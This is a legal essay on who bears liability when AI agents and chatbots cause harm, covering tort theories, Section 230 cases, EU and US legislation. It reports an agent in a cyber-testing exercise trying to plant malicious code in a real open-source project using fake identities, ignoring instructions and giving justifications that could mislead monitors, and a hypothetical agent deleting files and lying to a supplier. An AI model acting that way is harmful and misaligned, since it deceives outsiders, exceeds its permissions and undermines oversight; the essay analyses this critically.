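In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note that many legal rules depend on what someone intended, while AI programs have no intentions. They propose that courts use objective standards instead. A court could presume the intention that a person would have had in the program's place, or compare what the program did with what a reasonable person would have done. The people and companies that design and use the program would be responsible for it. Ayres and Balkin add that replacing a person with a program should not reduce the care that anyone owes. If an office manager had closed the storage account without looking inside, a court would ask whether a reasonable manager would have looked, and the agency could not expect an easier test for its software. This is a good way to decide how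 much care the freelancer could expect, but it is less useful for dividing the loss between the seller and the agency, because both would be responsible for the agent.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on the economic theory of delegation, in which the delegate knows more than the person who delegates and may not serve that person's interests. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt doubts that these will work as well on AI agents, because an agent cannot fear dismissal, works faster than a person can watch and may make decisions that nobody can interpret. He therefore wants agents to consider other people as well as their users, outsiders to be able to see what agents do, and liability rules to be clear. His account explains why the owner's conference was a risk. She could not have followed the agent's steps as they happened without giving up most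 of the time it saved her.

Herbosch thinks most of this is less new than it looks. He argues that tort law needs refinement but no overhaul, and compares the difficulty of tracing harm to an AI system with medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether a treatment made the patient worse. He sees the real difficulties in very complex systems, and in cases where much of the benefit goes to people other than those who would pay for the accidents. He also distinguishes people who rely on an AI agent voluntarily, such as a driver who chooses an autonomous car, from outsiders, such as a patient whose hospital uses AI without the patient's knowledge. The owner is like the driver, since she chose the agent, set its goal and took the savings, while the freelancer is like the patient. It would be reasonable for the owner to bear some losses of her own, such as an unwanted contract, that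 the freelancer should not have to bear.

Yao looks for the answer in the records. He borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who analysed how people plan and act together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do it together, fits his or her part to the other's, and adjusts as the other proceeds. Yao does not claim that an AI system can share a plan in this sense. He uses Bratman's conditions to find the point at which the user's plan and the agent's actions diverged, and then applies rules that courts already use for people who act together or through others. He would put four questions to the log of the interaction about each harmful step:

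- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Do the logged steps connect that goal to the harmful one as a means to an end?
- Did the harmful step stay within the permissions the agent had?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary, such as an irreversible act or one that affects outsiders, without confirmation?

For the storage account, the answer to all four questions is yes. Yao would treat the agent like an independent contractor, who receives a goal and chooses the means. A client is generally not liable for a contractor's methods, so the loss would tend to fall on whoever built or deployed an agent that could close the account without asking. If the logs had shown no connection with the owner's goal, Yao would compare the agent to an employee on a "frolic", who has abandoned the job for private purposes. The employer is not liable in that case, and Yao would hold the developer liable for a defective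 design.

A judge could answer these questions without understanding how the model works. The analogies are weaker. An independent contractor, or an employee acting outside the job, has to pay for the damage, which is part of why it is fair to release the client or employer. Software cannot pay, so Yao moves the liability to the developer or deployer. That may be good policy, but the old doctrines do not require it. They also excuse the owner too easily, because the owner gave the agent an administrator password and so controlled more of the means than the word "goal" suggests.

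### An agent that attacked a real project

A July 2026 incident tests these positions on more serious conduct. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It gave them a simulated computer network and told them to retrieve a protected piece of data from it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

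AISI set the task and ran the agent, so it was both user and deployer, and Anthropic was the developer. Like the freelancer, the maintainer was an outsider who had never agreed to anything. If he had suffered a loss, the outcome of the dispute would have depended on what AISI had instructed, permitted, foreseen and supervised.

Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had not forbidden it to use the open internet against people either, because such warnings had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task by permitted means. A later study suggests that a clearer instruction would have made the attack less likely but would not have ruled it out. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode with a simulator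 in place of the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its own earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and the model continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. Users usually put rules in their own prompt and not in such a summary, so the figure may overstate the problem.

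An instruction is therefore good evidence of what the user wanted, but it excuses her less once she has reason to think the agent may ignore it. The translation agency's owner could not escape responsibility simply by adding "don't harm anyone" to her request.

The permissions AISI granted mattered more. It had deliberately switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools, and it tested the models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that internet access was standard in AISI's tests at the time but no longer is. The agent used access its operator had given it and did not break out of anything. That access did not permit it to deceive people, just as the administrator password did not permit the destruction of a freelancer's drafts. But a permission determines how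 much damage an agent can do, and a court can establish from the settings who granted it, so it identifies the operator more reliably than an instruction does.

Foreseeability is harder to judge, because the answer depends on how precisely a court describes the event. Nobody could have foreseen that this agent would approach this maintainer, but it was much easier to predict that a persistent agent with internet access might go beyond its task. AISI acknowledged that it had once judged the risk acceptable and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved. Yao credits the scholar Anat Lior with the argument that such failures are foreseeable as a class, and agrees that this can establish a duty of care, but not that it settles how to share the fault. After AISI's disclosure, anyone who gives a similar model open internet access and a very difficult goal will have trouble claiming that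 the result was a surprise. The same will be true of companies that sell office agents once a few of those agents have deleted archives.

AISI's own account is most critical of its supervision of the test. It had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "You just don't test without monitoring", according to *AI agents went rogue again*. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety lab Apollo Research, called the experiment reasonable practice but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running. Only the operator could have provided that monitoring, and the speed of the shutdown suggests that it would have worked.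 A plaintiff could probably prove carelessness more easily on supervision than on any other point.

A seller can supervise an agent less directly, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. That would have saved the freelancer's work without anyone needing to know about her in advance.

### What the agent thought

If a human tester had attacked the project, a court would have wanted to know whether he believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise, because an honest mistake and a deliberate fraud lead to different claims. The follow-up study shows that this question helps little with a model. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but Järviniemi and colleagues found many of its justifications invalid. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. In many cases it also attacked in situations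 where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Five of the other six models in that comparison frequently did the same.

These findings support Ayres and Balkin's approach. If a model's stated beliefs can be a poor guide to what it does, a rule that depends on them would be unworkable, and it is better to ask whether somebody took an unreasonable risk. On their view, AISI could not have defended itself by showing what the agent thought. A reasonable human tester does not invent identities to deceive a stranger, and an organisation that sends an agent instead must meet the same standard.

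The findings raise a problem for Yao's reliance on logs, which he defines to include the agent's intermediate reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor reading the model's justifications might not flag the behaviour, because the reasoning makes the actions look acceptable. A judge could be misled in the same way. Logs are more reliable as records of what an agent did, and that is mostly all one needs to answer Yao's four questions. The answers for the attack resemble those for the storage account. AISI had set a goal, the agent attacked in order to reach it, and it affected outsiders without asking anyone. Whether it had permission is uncertain, because AISI had allowed the internet access but not this use of it. Yao would therefore look to AISI, which set the limits, and perhaps to Anthropic, which trained the model. He would not compare the agent to an employee on a frolic,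 since it never stopped trying to do its job.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn would eventually do things for which nobody is responsible. He starts from the traditional view that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they know enough about what is happening and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets that condition because the machine does what the maker designed it to do. When a machine develops its own rules from experience, Matthias argued, neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour, even in principle, so it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

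One reply is that somebody chose to release the machine. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices, not on the complexity of the technology. AISI knew it could not predict what Mythos 5 would do, and connected the model to the internet anyway. Similarly, we don't excuse the keeper of a dangerous dog for not knowing whom it will bite.

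The reply is convincing about compensation. People can foresee and limit a type of accident without foreseeing each instance, and the law has long made them pay on that basis. The reply is less convincing about blame. The seller of the office agent took a risk for thousands of customers and probably helped most of them, which is different from destroying a translator's drafts. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) separates who deserves blame from who must explain what happened and who must prevent the next case. In the July incident, nobody at AISI had deceived the maintainer, so perhaps nobody was to blame for the deception, but AISI still explained its mistakes publicly and announced tighter network controls and live monitoring.

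Part of Matthias's gap also remains in the law of fraud. The agency's agent falsely told the office-software supplier that a rival had offered a lower price. If an employee had invented that offer, the supplier could sue for deceit, which requires that someone knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. But the owner knew nothing about the lie, the seller had not programmed it, and the agent has no legal state of mind. California's rule does not help the supplier, because it only removes a defence, and the supplier's claim is missing an element. The supplier might persuade a court to undo the contract, since in many places even an innocent misstatement is enough for that, but punitive damages would be hard to get. Ayres and Balkin's presumed intention would fill this gap by treating the lie as if a person had told it. That seems right where the agency keeps the discount,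 since it would otherwise profit from a lie that would have exposed it to a claim if an employee had told it. It seems harsh if the owner cancels the contract as soon as she reads the agent's messages.

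## Rules that do not depend on who spoke

The supplier in the translation agency's case was told a lie but could not identify anyone who had told it. Defamation plaintiffs face a similar difficulty, because they need someone to whom a court can attribute the words. Some plaintiffs, legislators and commentators think courts should ask whether the company took proper care in building and selling the AI system, as they do when a car's brakes fail, instead of asking who authored its output.

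This approach lets a judge examine a developer's decisions without settling whose words a chatbot produced. The developer's employees don't pick the sentence that a particular user sees, but they pick the training data, the filters, the age limit and the warnings. The approach also removes the perverse incentive that Section 230 may create, because money that a developer spends on improving its model's answers counts in its favour.

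### The speed filter

The leading American case on design is the Ninth Circuit's *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had used the Speed Filter in the messaging app Snapchat, which displayed the phone's speed on a photo or video. Snapchat gave users trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them. According to the complaint, many users believed recording a speed above 100 would earn one.

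The parents of two of the men sued Snap for negligent design, and the trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. The Ninth Circuit reversed. It reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a product, not as a publisher, because Snap could have met its duty by removing the filter, without monitoring or changing what users sent each other. Snap also created the filter and the rewards itself, so the claim did not rest on information from anyone else. The court warned that the parents could not blame Snap for other users' videos of themselves speeding.

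Authorship therefore still mattered in *Lemmon*. The court could set aside who wrote the messages because Snap had obviously made the filter. The court did not decide whether Snap had been negligent.

### A chatbot as a product

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months messaging chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters often imitate fictional people. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders and Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not so far as they concerned ideas or expressions in the conversations.

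The company also invoked the First Amendment. Judge Conway accepted that it could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at all. According to Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, the judge observed that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM is a large language model.)

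The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so Tran overstates the decision by writing that it cleanly resolved the case as one of defective design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review it. Section 230 protects "information" from another provider, whether or not the Constitution protects that information. The statute could therefore still apply if AI output is not speech, though Tran thinks it would stop applying along with the First Amendment. The ruling would not necessarily hurt a defamed innkeeper's claim, because defamation depends on what readers understand, and readers can understand an accusation even if the Constitution doesn't protect it.

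### The Los Angeles verdict

The features at issue in a 2026 trial in Los Angeles were harder to separate from what users post than the dangerous feature in *Lemmon*, which Snap had invented. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without a request. In March the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in damages plus $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

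Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict under Section 230, arguing that K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June. She wrote that the evidence showed harm from Instagram's design features "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", and noted that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content.

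Both companies have appealed. Sunil (2026), in *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, counts more than 3,300 similar suits in California's state courts alone. Another trial ended in October when Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The Ninth Circuit treats promoting users' posts as publishing, but a California appeals court does not have to follow it.

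### Paint, mushrooms and the content objection

In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick criticizes the verdict. He argues that nobody would become addicted to an Instagram with the same endless scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications if every video showed paint drying, and concludes that the features do harm only through the content they deliver. He also quotes Goldman, who calls the line between design choices and decisions about publishing other people's content "illusory".

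The example shows that content is a necessary part of the harm, but that does not by itself excuse the company, just as a driver's part in a crash does not excuse the maker of a car with bad brakes. A more useful test is what the company would have had to do differently. Meta could switch off autoplay for children at midnight without reading, deleting or reordering any posts, but it could not stop its software from favouring upsetting posts without judging what they contain.

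The strength of Masnick's objection also depends on the kind of injury. The objection is weak if a girl loses sleep because the next video always starts, since it makes little difference what the videos show. It is persuasive if she stops eating because the videos praise thinness, since the content caused most of the harm. In a real case, one person may have both injuries, and a judge who tells jurors to ignore content cannot tell them how much of her depression to attribute to the design.

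The objection changes when the product is a chatbot, because software wrote everything the user read. Section 230 then offers little protection, and the developer's main defence is the First Amendment. Some design duties, such as checking ages or ending a session after two hours, don't dictate what the chatbot writes, but others do, at least in part. Tran cites California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have crisis-prevention protocols and make certain disclosures. A duty to answer talk of suicide with a helpline number is sensible, but it is still a rule about what the chatbot writes.

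In the American case *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product, since authors might otherwise be afraid to publish. It treated aeronautical charts differently, comparing them to a compass, and noted that other courts had classed them as products. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

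A chatbot that identifies mushrooms resembles both the book and the chart. When a company sells an app only for identifying mushrooms, users rely on it much as pilots rely on a chart, and a court has good reason to treat a fatal error as a defect. A general-purpose chatbot's answer about a mushroom is closer to a passage in a book, but it has no author whose reputation the user could check.

### Europe's new directive

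The European Union has settled part of this question in its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including an AI system that runs on the maker's own servers, unless it is free and open-source and not supplied commercially. The manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect, even if it was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one was likely.

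Liability depends on a company's place in the supply chain. A company counts as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its own name or trade mark on a product, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. A hotel-booking site that gives its own name to a chatbot it bought from another company might meet the first condition. Appearance matters here, as it does in the German doctrine of adoption, but it is used to decide who counts as the supplier rather than who counts as the speaker.

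The directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized harm to mental health;
- damage to property, other than the product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the data are used for professional purposes.

Financial losses count if they follow from one of these, such as the wages that an injured person loses. The preamble says that pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability, and loss of reputation is not on the list. Only individuals can claim, so the Munich publisher could not. The freelance translator could not claim for her lost drafts because she used them for work. All of them can still rely on other national laws, including defamation law.

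Even someone with a physical injury could struggle to claim compensation, because the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied the older directive to an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column said to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

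If a chatbot gave the same advice, the reader would argue that the software was defective because its maker had not tested it properly. The developer would answer that the software had worked and only the information was wrong. The reader has the better argument, since the software's purpose is to produce information, but the directive does not settle the question.

### Misled consumers

The directive does not cover money that a traveller loses because of a false answer. Consumer-protection law suits his case better. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, even if no statement is literally false. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.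 Villanueva thinks these standards suit Grok's verdicts on viral posts better than Section 230 does, because they apply to how X presents Grok and how far X encourages users to rely on it.

Consumer-protection law works best against what a company claims about its own system. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the seller of a tool for detecting AI-written text of advertising 98 per cent accuracy when testing on general text had found 53 per cent. The advertisement was plainly the seller's, so nobody had to ask who was responsible for any single result. But a consumer-protection claim can still depend on who spoke. In a complaint about one false answer, the FTC would have to show that the answer was the company's own representation. The court in Hamm had to decide that point against Aesthetify before it could find that the clinic had misled consumers.

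An unfairness claim does not depend on who spoke, but it covers fewer kinds of harm. Villanueva suggests that unreliable verification during a crisis causes an "informational injury", but since 1980 the FTC's policy has been to look mainly for financial loss and risks to health or safety.

Individuals cannot sue under Section 5, so enforcement depends on what the FTC chooses to pursue, and its priorities change with the government. The agency has reopened and set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose software wrote product reviews containing details its users had not supplied. Its reason, quoted by Villanueva, was that the order "unduly burdens AI innovation".

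State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, sometimes with much larger awards than the Los Angeles verdict. Sunil reports that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about misleading users over safety and enabling child sexual exploitation. In another New Mexico case in October, a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about privacy, and the award was $25 billion, according to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers*. These cases protect consumers, and an innkeeper defamed by a chatbot is not one of the people it misled.

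### Duties by role

The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance for each role, which take effect in stages. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in the course of its work. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applicants. The provider must manage risks, test for accuracy and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

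If Mobley had applied for jobs in Europe, Workday and the employers would each have had their own duties, which a court could have enforced without deciding whether Workday was the employers' legal agent. An ordinary booking chatbot is not high-risk, so its provider's main duty is to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI.

One of the Act's labelling rules does depend on something like authorship. A company that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, as a newspaper does for its articles.

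Regulators can fine companies that break these duties, but the Act gives injured people no right to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help them sue but abandoned it in 2025. The Product Liability Directive gives them some help, because it requires courts to presume a product defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

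The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their design, including their algorithms. Villanueva approves of regulating the design of a service and not just individual posts, but notes that nobody has clearly defined when a risk becomes systemic.

### What Congress is considering

In the United States, the 2023 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have removed Section 230 as a defence to claims over generative AI. Plaintiffs would still have had to prove everything else, including whose statement it was. The American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* notes that Congress could instead protect developers from liability for content that users direct a model to generate. The think tank, which generally favours free markets, considers both rules too broad and prefers laws against specific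 harms such as deepfakes.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer's liability would not depend on who authored the output. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate in September 2025 as *S. 2937* (2025). A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise and, even if it had been careful, for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. A person claiming defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Supporters quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* note that American law already applies such rules to products from car brakes to aspirin.

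The bill is much more lenient toward deployers. A company that uses a system as its developer intended would not be liable under the bill merely for that use, and the court would have to dismiss the company from the suit if the developer was taking part and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would take its place. Air Canada and Aesthetify were held responsible for their chatbots regardless of who had built them. The bill would reverse that for claims under its own rules, but it would not override stronger state protections. It would also bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract, which would help a clinic whose supplier had excluded liability for wrong answers.

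The innkeeper might gain little from the bill. Its findings describe its rules as operating "without implicating expressive speech", and a developer could cite this against anyone who sued under the bill instead of for defamation. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it was enacted, which Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* describes as a possible due-process problem. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

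The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, recommends that Congress not allow states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models" (quoted in Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*). This is reasonable when a user has a chatbot write a libel and then posts it. It should not cover a chatbot's false accusation in answer to an innocent question, because the user has done nothing unlawful.

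Many conversations fall between those examples. Tran expects developers to argue that broad state duties, such as constant monitoring, punish them for what users do. She thinks states would respond by writing narrower rules, which might be clearer but would cover fewer harms.

Lawmakers have drafted or discussed several other proposals, none of which Congress has passed. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, released two days before the framework, would repeal Section 230 and treats developers' liability differently, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators have discussed combining an override of state laws with a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would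 let Washington block unsafe models*. In October a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Carrier and publisher by turns

Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, would hold deployers responsible without such legislation. In his June 2026 post *AI and Liability* on the blog Schneier on Security, he argues that internet companies claim to be carriers or publishers depending on which helps them at the time, and that the law should treat an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hires people to write summaries has to answer for their mistakes, and if using software instead freed it from that responsibility, it would have a strong reason to replace those people.

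The complaint about switching roles is only partly fair, since a review site can be the host of its reviews and the speaker of its fraud badge. The complaint has more force when a company claims both roles for the same output. Tran explains that AI companies might want to do this because they would have two defences if a chatbot's answer were both protected speech and somebody else's information. A company that tests these defences in court could lose both, which may be why OpenAI defended itself against Walters with ordinary defamation law.

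Schneier's comparison with human writers is sound, but it supports less liability than he implies. A newspaper is not liable for every inaccuracy, since a plaintiff must also prove fault and the other elements of defamation. Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of 10 per cent and five trillion searches a year. The estimate assumes that every search produces an AI summary, and he accepts that most of the errors are harmless.

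He also accepts that some services may close, such as AI lawyers and doctors that cannot earn enough to cover their mistakes, and sees no reason for the law to accommodate untrustworthy systems. But a service can be worth having even if its operator cannot afford to pay for every mistake. Suppose a free chatbot answers a million questions about medicines a year and earns two cents from each, or $20,000 in total. One answer a year causes an injury that costs $50,000, while other answers prevent two equally costly injuries. The public is $50,000 better off. If the operator must pay for the injury and receives nothing for those the chatbot prevents, it will close the service.

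A rule based on carelessness would let the operator continue if it had taken reasonable precautions, but the injured person would then bear the loss. The EU directive and the AI LEAD Act are stricter, but a claimant must still prove a defect, and one wrong answer in a million may not be enough. The AI LEAD Act would make claims over the medicines chatbot harder to win, because a claimant must normally identify a better design that the developer could reasonably have used.

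### One chatbot and three mistakes

Suppose a booking site's chatbot makes three mistakes. It assures a guest with a nut allergy that a hotel's breakfast contains no nuts, and she ends up in hospital. It tells a second guest that he can cancel for free, and he loses €200. It tells a third that an innkeeper has a conviction for fraud, and she books elsewhere. The same software fault may have caused all three, but the rules treat them very differently.

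| Route | Allergic guest | Guest who lost €200 | Innkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| American product claims | Possible, if the court sees a design defect and not just bad advice | Generally no, because the loss is only financial | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, if the answer counts as a defect in the software | No | No |
| Consumer protection | A regulator can act | The best fit, though he may need another claim to recover the money | Little direct help |
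| EU AI Act | No damages under the Act itself | The same | The same |
| Need to attribute the answer? | Often not | Yes, if he wants the site to honour it | Yes, for defamation |

According to Schneier on Security, Google's AI summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he is suing in Ontario. He was not injured by a product and did not buy anything because of the summary. His complaint is that people read a false statement about him, so he needs a court to decide whose statement it was.

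European data protection law partly avoids the question of who spoke. A person can demand that a company correct or erase inaccurate personal data about them, whoever wrote it, and can seek compensation for a violation. In 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely described him as having murdered two of his children. But preventing a model from generating a false sentence again is much harder than deleting a stored one.

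Evidence about an AI system's design can help a defamed person, but only if the court attributes the words to the defendant. Walters lost partly because he had no proof of carelessness. Records of a developer's testing, or a breach of a statutory duty to test, could supply that proof.
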